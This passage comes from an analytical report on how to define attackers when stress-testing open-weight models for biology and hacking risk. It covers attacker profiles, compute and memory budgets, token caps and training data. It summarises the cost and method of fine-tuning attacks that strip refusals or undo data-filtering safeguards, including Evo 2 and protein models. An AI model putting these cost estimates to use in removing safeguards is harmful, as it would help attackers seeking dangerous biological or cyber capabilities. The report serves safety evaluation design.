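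For hacking, he uses the security company Mandiant's figures on dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less and about 12% lasted more than six months.

Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism data cover preparation and the hacking data cover the period after the attacker gets in, so he treats both as rough proxies. Dwell time also ends when the defender notices the attacker, so a short figure may reflect an alert defender rather than a hurried attacker. Neither dataset shows how long someone would spend retraining a model, so a tester who needs a time limit for that will have to justify it separately.

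### A microbiologist and a criminal group

One of Zhang's two example profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4] who has trained in microbiology and works alone. The researcher can use a shared university laboratory, has little money, and has been pursuing the plan for several months. Zhang expects a model to help this person more with planning than with facts, because they already know the field. He would test the model on multi-step planning tasks, using people with doctorates rather than second-year undergraduates to stand in for the attacker.

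The other is a criminal group, [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. It has five members under an informal leader, commercially available hacking tools, rented infrastructure and a moderate amount of money. The members know little about their targets and want to be paid quickly. Zhang would test whether the model speeds up research on a target and lets less expert people carry out particular attacks. He suggests several continuous sessions, to reflect a group that can coordinate but won't work on the same target for long.

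The codes don't quite fit the descriptions. The researcher has "minimal experience" with AI beyond consumer interfaces, which matches S1 rather than S2, the level for someone who runs their own copy of a model. The criminals are coded S3, but their fluency with AI is "intermediate", which is the name of S2. They also rent their infrastructure, although I3 is for attackers who own and control theirs.

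These differences are each about one tier, but they suggest that two testers could read the same description and assign different profiles. Zhang assessed his system himself, against 13 criteria from earlier work on classification. The assessment did not include a trial in which several people independently coded the same attacker. Such a trial would be worth doing before anyone uses the codes to compare results across companies.

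A bigger problem for worst-case testing is that neither the researcher nor the criminals reach S4, so they could not do the fine-tuning that a worst-case test simulates on their own. Zhang suggests matching the testers' effort to the attacker's skill, with jailbreak prompts for S1 and fine-tuning and scaffolds for S4. A tester who followed this rule for the researcher would leave out fine-tuning. That might be reasonable for a hosted model, but if the model is open-weight, the researcher could download a version that someone more skilled had modified, which the test would not have covered.

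The definition for such a case needs two profiles, one for whoever modifies the model and one for whoever uses it. Suppose the modifier is a small team at S4 with $100,000 and three months, and the user is the microbiologist with a laboratory and almost no AI skills. Testers would first retrain the model, using up to the team's full budget and time. They would then measure how much the retrained model helps someone with the microbiologist's knowledge who uses it through an ordinary chat window. A single profile would wrongly give the microbiologist engineering skills or the engineers a laboratory.

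The criminals have between $50,000 and $1 million, which could pay for someone at S4. Zhang defines financial capacity partly as the ability to buy personnel and services, but he also treats the six attributes as independent. Hiring takes time, and this group's horizon of a week at most probably rules it out. With six months, a group with the same budget could be a very different attacker, so a profile should state whether the skill level includes people the attacker might hire.

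### Choosing between a ladder and a profile

Ranked tiers of attackers suit decision-makers. RAND says companies and policymakers need incremental categories of attacker so that they can set stricter security requirements for more capable models. Five levels are easy to remember and to write into a policy. Each level includes the abilities of those below it, so it is also clear which of two levels describes the stronger attacker.

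That certainty comes from ignoring attackers whose strengths are uneven. On RAND's scale, the microbiologist's budget fits OC1 and their available time fits around OC3, but they have none of the information-security experience that either level requires. The level in between, OC2, describes a capable professional hacker with a $10,000 budget, who has almost nothing in common with the microbiologist. RAND admits that putting funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure on a single scale is a simplification. It advises readers to find the level that fits best and adjust for the differences, which for an attacker like this would amount to writing a profile.

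With profiles, some attackers have no ranking at all. Let *a* and *b* be two profiles, with *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ as their tiers on attribute *i*. Attacker *a* is at least as capable as attacker *b* only if

*a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for all six attributes.

The microbiologist has more domain knowledge and time than the criminals, but the criminals are ahead on the other four attributes, at least as Zhang codes them. Neither is the stronger attacker overall, so a reassuring test result for one would not necessarily apply to the other. Describing both as "moderately capable" would hide these differences.

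Profiles also translate more directly into test settings. If the attacker already knows how to do some of the steps, Zhang suggests giving those steps to the model in advance, so that it doesn't lose marks on work the attacker can do without help. A group with specialised roles calls for several testers who divide the work. Zhang also asks whether five or a hundred attempts at a task better reflect an attacker's time and money. A tester can't answer that from the label "well-resourced", which some companies' safety policies use without explanation.

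Using profiles adds complexity. Five attributes with five tiers each and one with four give 12,500 possible profiles, and no developer can test more than a few. Some combinations are also very unlikely, such as an institution of more than 100 people with less than $1,000. A developer could choose the few profiles that suit its model, so outsiders need to see why it picked those and left out others.

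Zhang's argument for a common list of attributes holds even if developers disagree about which attackers matter. He compares the situation to ratings of companies' environmental and social performance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that the scores from six rating agencies differed widely, and that 38% of the divergence arose because the agencies rated different sets of attributes. Test results based on different attacker attributes could be hard to compare for the same reason.

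For most tests it makes sense to use both forms. The ladder from Tse and colleagues can help decide roughly who will modify the weights, because its levels are based on the technical work involved. A profile can then specify the details, with separate entries for laboratory access, computing, the ability to follow a recipe and the ability to design one. The tier codes should have actual figures beside them. F4, for example, runs from $1 million to $10 million, so two attackers with the same code could differ tenfold in how much training they can afford.

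## Setting the compute and time budget

Attacker definitions usually give the budget in dollars. Before planning a training run, a tester has to convert that budget into chip time, memory and weeks of work. Readers need the same conversion to judge the result.

### From dollars to GPU hours

Let *B* be the budget, *p* the rent for one GPU for an hour, and *H* the number of GPU hours in the original training run. The attacker can rent *B*/*p* hours, and as a share of the original run this comes to

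*B* / (*p* × *H*)

For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI gives *H* as 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. An attacker with "seven figures" could have as little as $1 million, which at $2 an hour buys 500,000 hours, or about 24% of the run. The same description covers a budget of $9.9 million, which buys 4.95 million hours, enough to repeat the run more than twice.

The $2 price is a guess that quickly goes out of date. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. By August it was close to $3, according to Silicon Data figures in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. Customers who want chips without a long contract pay more. The cloud company Nebius raised its rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud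 Operator Hikes Prices*. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites offers from $1.38 to $12.29 for an H100.

| H100 rent per hour | Hours for $1 million | Share of the gpt-oss-120b run | Runs that $9.9 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | 588,000 | 28% | 2.8 |
| $2.00 | 500,000 | 24% | 2.4 |
| $2.35 | 426,000 | 20% | 2.0 |
| $3.00 | 333,000 | 16% | 1.6 |
| $4.50 | 222,000 | 11% | 1.05 |

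A budget at the top of the seven-figure range would cover the whole training run at every price in the table, although OpenAI assumes its attacker lacks the means to train such a model.

The problem is worse for the smaller model in the same release. OpenAI says gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer hours to train, which works out to a little over 210,000. At $2 an hour, even $1 million would pay for that run about twice. An attacker definition that is consistent for one model can therefore contradict itself for another, so a tester should recalculate the share for each release.

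A budget line avoids these problems if it gives the chip, the hours, the hourly price and the date, for example "500,000 H100-hours, costing $1 million at $2 an hour in January 2026".

### From GPU hours to operations

Different chips do different amounts of work in an hour, so testers also count arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Training never reaches that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If the attacker's software achieves 40% of it, one hour yields

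3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.

On that assumption, $1 million at $2 an hour buys 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the gpt-oss-120b run used about 3 × 10²⁴.

Compute can also be estimated from the model itself, since training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight used. Gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion weights for any one token. OpenAI says only that the model trained on "trillions of tokens". If the number was 15 trillion, the run needed about 4.6 × 10²³ operations, less than a sixth of the other estimate.

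OpenAI's chips may have run far below 40% of their peak, or the 2.1 million hours may include work other than a single pass over the training text, such as reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell. When a developer publishes GPU hours, it is safer to express the attacker's budget as a share of those hours, though this assumes that the attacker's software is as efficient as the developer's. An attacker with software half as efficient needs twice the money. Some laws set their thresholds in operations, so a tester may still need to report the number of operations and how they were counted.

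Counting operations is most useful for estimating the cost of a planned attack. If refusal removal takes 10 million tokens of training text, it requires about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations for gpt-oss-120b. That is 13 minutes on one H100 at 40% efficiency, for less than 50 cents. The actual cost would be higher, because the attacker also pays for loading the model, checking the results and repeating failed runs.

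Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to generate its own attempts. Training on a million attempts of 20,000 tokens each would take about 425 H100-hours. Generating them uses chips much less efficiently and would take about another 1,100 hours, assuming the chips run at 5% of peak. The total is a little over $3,000 at $2 an hour. Hacking attempts can run much longer than 20,000 tokens, and the chips sit idle while the model waits for its tools, so a realistic figure could be ten or a hundred times higher. Even then, an attacker with several million dollars could afford many such runs. With a model this sparse, chip time may be less of a constraint than a shortage of good training tasks and of people who know what to do when a run goes wrong.

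### How much memory the attacker needs

A rented chip is useless if the model does not fit. In ordinary full fine-tuning, each weight needs about 16 bytes of memory:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself.
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which tells the trainer which way to adjust it.
- 12 bytes for the optimiser, the part of the software that makes the adjustments. It keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages, at 4 bytes each.

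A model with one trillion weights therefore needs 16,000 gigabytes of memory, or 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, not counting memory for the intermediate results of training. In practice the attacker would probably rent 256. At $2.35 an hour each, they would cost about $14,400 a day, or $202,000 for two weeks.

An attacker who trains a low-rank adapter can compress the original weights, which stay fixed and need no gradients or optimiser state. OpenAI stored most of gpt-oss in a format that uses 4.25 bits per weight, at which a trillion weights take up 531 gigabytes. An adapter with a billion trainable parameters adds 16 gigabytes, at 16 bytes each. The total of 547 gigabytes fits on one machine with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, and leaves 93 gigabytes for intermediate results. That machine costs about $450 a day, or $6,300 for two weeks.

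An individual with a few thousand dollars can therefore train an adapter for a trillion-weight model, if the software supports the compressed format. Full fine-tuning requires a team that can pay hundreds of thousands of dollars and keep 32 machines working together. Attackers can reduce the 16 bytes per weight, for example by using an optimiser that stores less precise records, so the boundary between the two attackers is not fixed.

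For gpt-oss-120b, the gap is narrower. Full fine-tuning needs about 1,870 gigabytes, or 24 H100s. The compressed model takes up 65 gigabytes, which leaves only 15 on a single H100 for an adapter and everything else, so two chips would be more comfortable.

An attacker who rents chips also faces limited supply and long contracts, which the hourly price doesn't reflect. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that even 64 H100s were hard to get, and half the providers it asked had sold out completely. Most large providers prefer contracts of at least a year. An attacker who needs 256 chips for a fortnight but has to sign for a year would pay about $5.3 million instead of $202,000. These barriers probably matter little for training adapters but a great deal for full fine-tuning of the largest models. They don't affect a group that already owns the chips.

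### What published attacks have cost

Removing refusals was cheap from early on. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one GPU and less than $200 to undo the safety training of models that Meta had released that year (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*). Both the models and the price are now out of date. Casper and colleagues later estimated that undoing a safeguard more durable than any they knew of would cost tens of dollars.

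OpenAI's test is at the other end, with a simulated budget at least 5,000 times that $200. Two full tiers of Zhang's money scale, covering $1,000 to $1 million, lie between the two budgets. These tiers include many attackers a developer might worry about, such as small criminal groups and individuals with savings.

One long training run can cover part of this gap. Wallace and colleagues plotted biology scores against the number of training steps, and the model passed the human experts on a set of free-response questions during training. The plot doesn't include costs. If a developer added them, readers could see roughly what $10,000 or $100,000 of training had achieved. Each point would be a lower bound on what that budget could achieve, because someone with only $10,000 would choose different settings from someone planning to spend $1 million.

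### The budget for running the model

Inference means running a model that has already been trained. Each attempt at a task uses tokens, and testers usually cap the number. Several studies from 2026 vary that cap and show that it can determine the result.

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, published tests of models on hacking tasks with 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens.

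A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. The horizon at the frontier was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in AISI's set took a human 12 hours as of May 2026, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

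The effect seems to occur because longer tasks need more tokens even when the model makes few mistakes. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each task with the time a person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. Extending AISI's trend gives billions for a week's work. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. When AISI gave models up to 100 million, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

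Attempts are too inexpensive to justify a sharp division between low token caps for poor attackers and high caps for rich ones. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so someone with $1,000 could pay for about a hundred of them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, does suggest a similar division, in which results at high budgets are informative about well-resourced actors and results at low budgets about misuse by people with less.

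The cost may burden the tester more than the attacker. Running 71 tasks five times each at $10 an attempt comes to about $3,550 for one model, while an attacker may care about only one target. A 2.5-million-token cap saves the tester money, but it describes a hobbyist poorly. It better fits someone who is in a hurry or using a home computer. At 500 tokens a second, a home computer would need 28 hours for one attempt of 50 million tokens.

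#### Where extra tokens help

McFadyen and colleagues ran the same procedure on seven benchmarks, with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The benefit of a larger budget varied widely:

| Benchmark | Change in token budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
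| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The starting points are the budgets other testers typically use, which were already generous for the two software benchmarks. The gains also vary widely between models, with a spread of 11 points either side of the average on FrontierMath. All ten models were still improving on AISI's narrow hacking tasks when they reached the 50-million-token cap, so their scores there are also lower bounds.

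The benefit of repeated attempts depends heavily on whether the model gets feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even the lower figure overstates what an attacker could achieve, because a question counted as solved if any of the model's answers was right, and someone without the answer key wouldn't know which one to use.

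In hacking, an attacker often gets this feedback without extra effort, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. So it was reasonable for AISI to tell models when they had succeeded in its hacking tests. In biology, the feedback may require a laboratory and weeks of waiting, so a tester simulating an attacker without a laboratory should withhold the test answers.

OpenAI's results fit this pattern. Wallace and colleagues had many copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer to each. Using more copies did not improve the score on either test they tried. But majority voting gives the model no chance to look something up or correct a mistake, so the result doesn't rule out gains from longer attempts.

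#### Choosing the cap

Irregular proposes cost per success as a way to judge whether an attack makes economic sense. If an attempt with a cap of *t* tokens costs *c*(*t*) on average and succeeds with probability *p*(*t*), the expected cost of one success is

*c*(*t*) / *p*(*t*)

At a very low token cap, almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. This cost falls as the cap rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the cap with the lowest cost per success, to learn as much as possible without overspending.

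The cap at the bottom of the curve is too low for a worst-case test. It fits a criminal who attacks many targets and wants each success to be cheap, but an intelligence service trying to get into one particular network would keep spending well past that point. The better rule for such an attacker is to raise the cap until the success rate stops rising or the simulated budget runs out, and to publish the whole curve.

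### Calendar time

An attacker definition that sets a budget of GPU hours but no deadline or number of chips leaves open how long the attack can take. An attacker would use up 500,000 GPU hours in 20 days on 1,024 chips, almost 11 months on 64 chips, or seven years on a single machine with eight chips.

More chips do not speed up work in which each step depends on the result of the last. An attacker can try ten learning rates at once on ten machines, but cannot fix a flawed reward function before seeing the model exploit it. If a training run takes ten days and working out what went wrong takes another four, three months allow about six rounds. A team that needs eight rounds cannot finish in that time, however much it spends. A definition of the attacker that includes a deadline should therefore give the number of training rounds the testers went through as well as the hours they used.

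Attackers may also have to wait for hardware. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. An attacker with enough money but no contract could have spent half a year looking for chips.

A patient attacker can also wait for better models. AISI estimated that the time horizon of frontier models on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. At that rate, the time horizon grows almost sixfold in a year. Those are mostly closed models, but AISI estimates that the best open ones are only 4 to 7 months behind in hacking. By comparison, OpenAI's retraining barely raised gpt-oss's hacking scores. An attacker may therefore well gain more hacking capability by waiting a year than by spending a million dollars on training.

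A long time limit is awkward for a test of a single release because an attacker with two years could keep improving the released model but would more likely switch to a newer one. The tester can simulate the improvements and leave the newer model to the next developer's test. The attacker's time limit should therefore end roughly when a better open model is likely to be available, and the tester should state this cutoff in the definition. A limit of two weeks would be too short for almost any attacker who plans ahead, since Zhang's longest tier starts at six months.

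### How a budget ages

Released weights stay available for years, and a dollar will probably buy more training each year. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated that the computing performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

Training methods improve as well, so the same result takes fewer operations. Let *h* be the yearly improvement in hardware per dollar and *a* the yearly improvement in methods. After *t* years, a budget of *B* does the work that

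*B* × (*h* × *a*)^*t*

would do today. How fast methods for fine-tuning improve is much less certain than the hardware trend. The values of *a* below are assumptions, from no progress to a tripling each year.

| Case | *h* | *a* | What $1 million does after two years, in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress in either | 1.00 | 1 | $1.0 million |
| Slow | 1.36 | 1 | $1.8 million |
| Middle | 1.49 | 2 | $8.9 million |
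| Fast | 1.66 | 3 | $25 million |

The top row is less far-fetched than it looks. Epoch AI's figures are for buying chips, but attackers mostly rent, and rents rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that H100 rents had risen 35% since January. A fixed sum therefore bought about a quarter fewer H100-hours than at the start of the year. For the newer B200 chip, the sources differ too much to be useful. Asianet Newsable gives a rise of 120%, while Silicon Data's prices for January to August imply less than 20%.

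Hardware performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. A two-year projection will therefore be too low if it starts just before a new generation, and probably too high if it starts just after.

Inference budgets go out of date in the same way, because newer models often need fewer tokens for the same task. McFadyen and colleagues found this on four of the six benchmarks where they measured it. An attempt that costs $60 today may soon cost a few dollars, and a cap that seemed generous at release will look too low.

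A developer can respond by stating when its claim expires or by testing with more money than the attacker has now. In the middle case, a test covering a $1 million attacker for two years after release should use about $9 million of training at today's prices. That is within OpenAI's seven figures only if the testers actually spend near the top of the range.

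## Deciding what data and subject knowledge the attacker has

An attacker with money and chips still needs training data. OpenAI's definition lets the attacker collect data in the relevant field, but it doesn't specify what data they can obtain, whether they have the expertise to select and check it, or whether anyone has the practical skill to act on the model's answers.

Someone who downloads 50,000 microbiology papers has data. Picking out the 2,000 papers worth training on, and noticing that two of them contradict each other, takes expertise. Carrying out a procedure that the trained model recommends takes practical skill, which the person may lack even if they chose the papers well. Zhang rates expertise and practical skill on a single scale of domain knowledge, but a definition should list them separately because they can belong to different people.

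### What OpenAI gave its biology attacker

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss in biology using both public data and data that existed only inside OpenAI. They list four public sets, all made to test models rather than train them: graduate-level biology questions, multiple-choice questions on sensitive areas of biology and chemistry, problems in planning DNA cloning, and exercises on laboratory procedures.

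OpenAI added its own datasets, including multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry and a "brainstorming" set about tacit knowledge, which it created with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. It also included the web-browsing data it had used to train Deep Research, its product for long research tasks.

The last part of the training data was synthetic. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had o3 insert errors into existing procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. This gets around the shortage of people who can mark answers, because the inserted error is itself the right answer. But the model practises only on the kinds of errors that o3 can produce. In TroubleshootingBench, one of the final tests, biologists with doctorates devised the errors, using procedures from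 their own laboratory work. The retrained model stayed below the expert baseline on that test, which may be partly because it had practised on synthetic errors.

An outsider could download the public sets and probably imitate much of the synthetic set, but could not get the Gryphon set or the browsing data. Wallace and colleagues give no score for a model trained only on the public sets, so readers cannot tell how much the private data contributed. A tester could measure this by training first on the public data, then adding the synthetic data, then the private data, and publishing the score at each stage.

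The simulated attacker also had practice material from some of the people who made the tests. Gryphon helped build the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, and the cloning problems come from the same collection as ProtocolQA, the test on published procedures. If this overlap had any effect, it probably raised the scores, which makes the reassuring result on those two tests a little stronger.

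OpenAI also looked at whether an attacker could gain much by restoring biology text held back from the original training. It had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker may get no quick gains from more biology text. But this comparison concerns the halved datasets, so it provides little evidence about what an attacker could gain from the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

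### An expert trains the model and a novice uses it

Wallace and colleagues used some internal OpenAI datasets that a novice probably could not have assembled, which they say helps them estimate an upper bound on the risk from novices.

The remark makes sense only if the attacker is two people. OpenAI's High level in biology depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Someone else must therefore have assembled the data, trained the model and passed it on, a route that Tse and colleagues also describe. The test simulates an expert who trains the model for a novice to use.

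OpenAI's test simulates in detail only the expert who trains the model, not the novice who uses it. OpenAI put its questions directly to the model, so no novice could misread an answer, ask the wrong question or spill a sample. If a novice could get no better answers than these, the scores are a kind of upper bound, but only for the data OpenAI collected. Wallace and colleagues say that better data needs careful curation by specialists, so an attacker with a better-informed trainer could exceed the bound.

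### An attacker defined by a dataset

Testers can also decide first what data the attacker has, then set the attacker's other resources accordingly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that had never seen text about biological threats would be hard to teach about them later. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove anything related to those threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

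They then gave an attacker 24,453 documents on related but fairly harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each attack trained the model on all the documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. Each step used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, which works out to about 9,300 steps, close to the 10,000 they report. They ran four such attacks, two on all the weights and two with low-rank adapters.

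The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. They also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after further training on Wikipedia text. That same training quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the other leading safeguards, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

The filter's list of forbidden terms came from the same 24,453 documents that this attacker had, so the attacker held a good sample of what the developers had tried to remove. But the documents were raw scientific text, without the practice questions and marked answers that OpenAI's trainers used. O'Brien and colleagues say that different attacks could probably extract more.

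Computation did not limit the attacks. All four took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one run on all the weights would cost about $50. They treat this as the price of undoing the safeguard, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as resistant up to that point. O'Brien and colleagues concede, however, that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run 10,000.

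They think finding good data may be the harder part. Their documents came from the WMDP project, whose datasets and test questions together cost more than $200,000 to make, about 4,000 times as much as the training run. They therefore suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help.

The comparison is suggestive but probably overstates the obstacle. The $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need in order to train on documents. At least some of the documents are published biology papers, and collecting papers is much cheaper than having specialists write questions. But WMDP was built to be fairly harmless, and dangerous material could be much harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the harm it can do.

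#### When the attacker supplies the information at run time

An attacker who has the documents may not need to train the model on them. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

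O'Brien and colleagues raise the objection to their own result that if the information is easy to look up, a person could read it without the model's help. This objection has some force because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. The test shows that a filtered model can answer questions from an abstract it is given, but not whether it could combine fifty papers into a workable plan, which would be much more useful to an attacker. A definition of the attacker should still state which documents the attacker can put in front of the model, separately from those used for training and from any search tool.

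### Models of genes and proteins

Some models are trained on biological sequences instead of text. They can predict, for example, whether a mutation will stop a protein from working. Many are open-weight, and some developers leave viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution. Deciding what data the attacker has is easier for these models, because scientists publish sequences in large databases that label each one by organism. An attacker can often download the sequences the developer left out.

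In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and fine-tunes them on public biological datasets. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a DNA model. Its developers had excluded from the training data viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including humans.

The model recovered faster when the new data was closer to the target. To simulate an attacker who lacks data on one virus, Wei and colleagues left a species out of the training set and trained on its close relatives. After 50 steps, which took less than one H100-hour, the model predicted the missing species' sequences about as well as harmless ones from its original training. They then left out a whole genus, the next larger grouping. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps reduced the model's perplexity,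 a measure of how poorly it predicts a sequence, by about 20%. In another, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement.

The type of data also mattered. Wei and colleagues measured how well the model ranked the effects of mutations, scored from 0 (no relationship with laboratory results) to 1 (perfect agreement). Fine-tuning on viral sequences for 29 H100-hours raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained on unfiltered data. Without fine-tuning, they reached 0.159 on nearly the same task by fitting a simple formula to the model's internal activity using 5,600 measured mutations. An attacker with a modest set of laboratory measurements could therefore do about as well as one with a large collection of raw sequences. Both scores are low, and Wei and colleagues do not think the model's current abilities are readily exploitable.

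Evo 2 has no unfiltered version, so nobody can tell how much ability the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained their own protein models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then retrained the filtered models on the excluded families until those models matched the unfiltered ones. The most expensive recovery took only 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The retrained models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins.

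Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is "not durable" against an attacker with the relevant data, while O'Brien and colleagues call it tamper-resistant, although the attacks in both cases cost less than $100. Part of the disagreement comes from what data each attacker had. Maiwald and colleagues' attacker could train on the protein families the developers had excluded, in runs of up to 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the length of the original training. The attacker in *Deep Ignorance* had about 0.06% of the length of that model's original training. The tokens and models in the two studies are not really comparable, but the studies made quite different assumptions about the attacker's data.

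### What novices did with capable models

None of these tests shows whether a person could act on what the model knows. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) turned off.

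In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

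Other measures favoured the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the AI group succeeded. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

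The models in the trial included o3, which generally outscored the retrained gpt-oss on OpenAI's biology tests. Help from a model that answers written questions well was evidently not enough for novices to complete the laboratory work. One reason seems to be that novices could not tell good answers from bad. In the cloning task, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert would have caught more of these mistakes.

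The other reason is tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a sample sterile or recognise unhealthy cells by eye. OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge measures whether a model can pick the right description of such know-how, but someone who reads the description still has to learn the skill. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique. The need for tacit knowledge did not always stop people, though. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it requires tacit knowledge.

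The participants had both disadvantages and advantages compared with a real attacker. They could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and nobody had fine-tuned a model for them. But they had a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and the trial split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial ended in August 2025, and models, specialised biology tools and people's skill in using them have all improved since.

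The trial gives some evidence of how much a novice can do today, but better evidence that an attacker definition needs a separate line for the user. Testers who want to make a claim about novices should either have novices use the modified model or say that the score covers only the model.

### Why data for hacking is easier to get

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for hacking on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions. Because a program can instantly check whether the model has found the hidden text in a challenge, the trainer needs no specialist to mark the answers and can let the model try thousands of times. In biology, a comparable check requires an expert, a detailed marking scheme or a laboratory.

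Models of genes and proteins fall between the two. They can be trained without anyone marking answers, because they learn by predicting parts of sequences already in the database. But finding out whether a newly designed sequence works requires laboratory tests.

The hacking attacker had plenty of data, but retraining barely improved gpt-oss. The exercises covered cryptography well but included no real-world zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker. An intelligence agency with a private stock of zero-days would have quite different training data from a hobbyist, so a definition for hacking should specify whether the attacker has only public exercises or also real examples.

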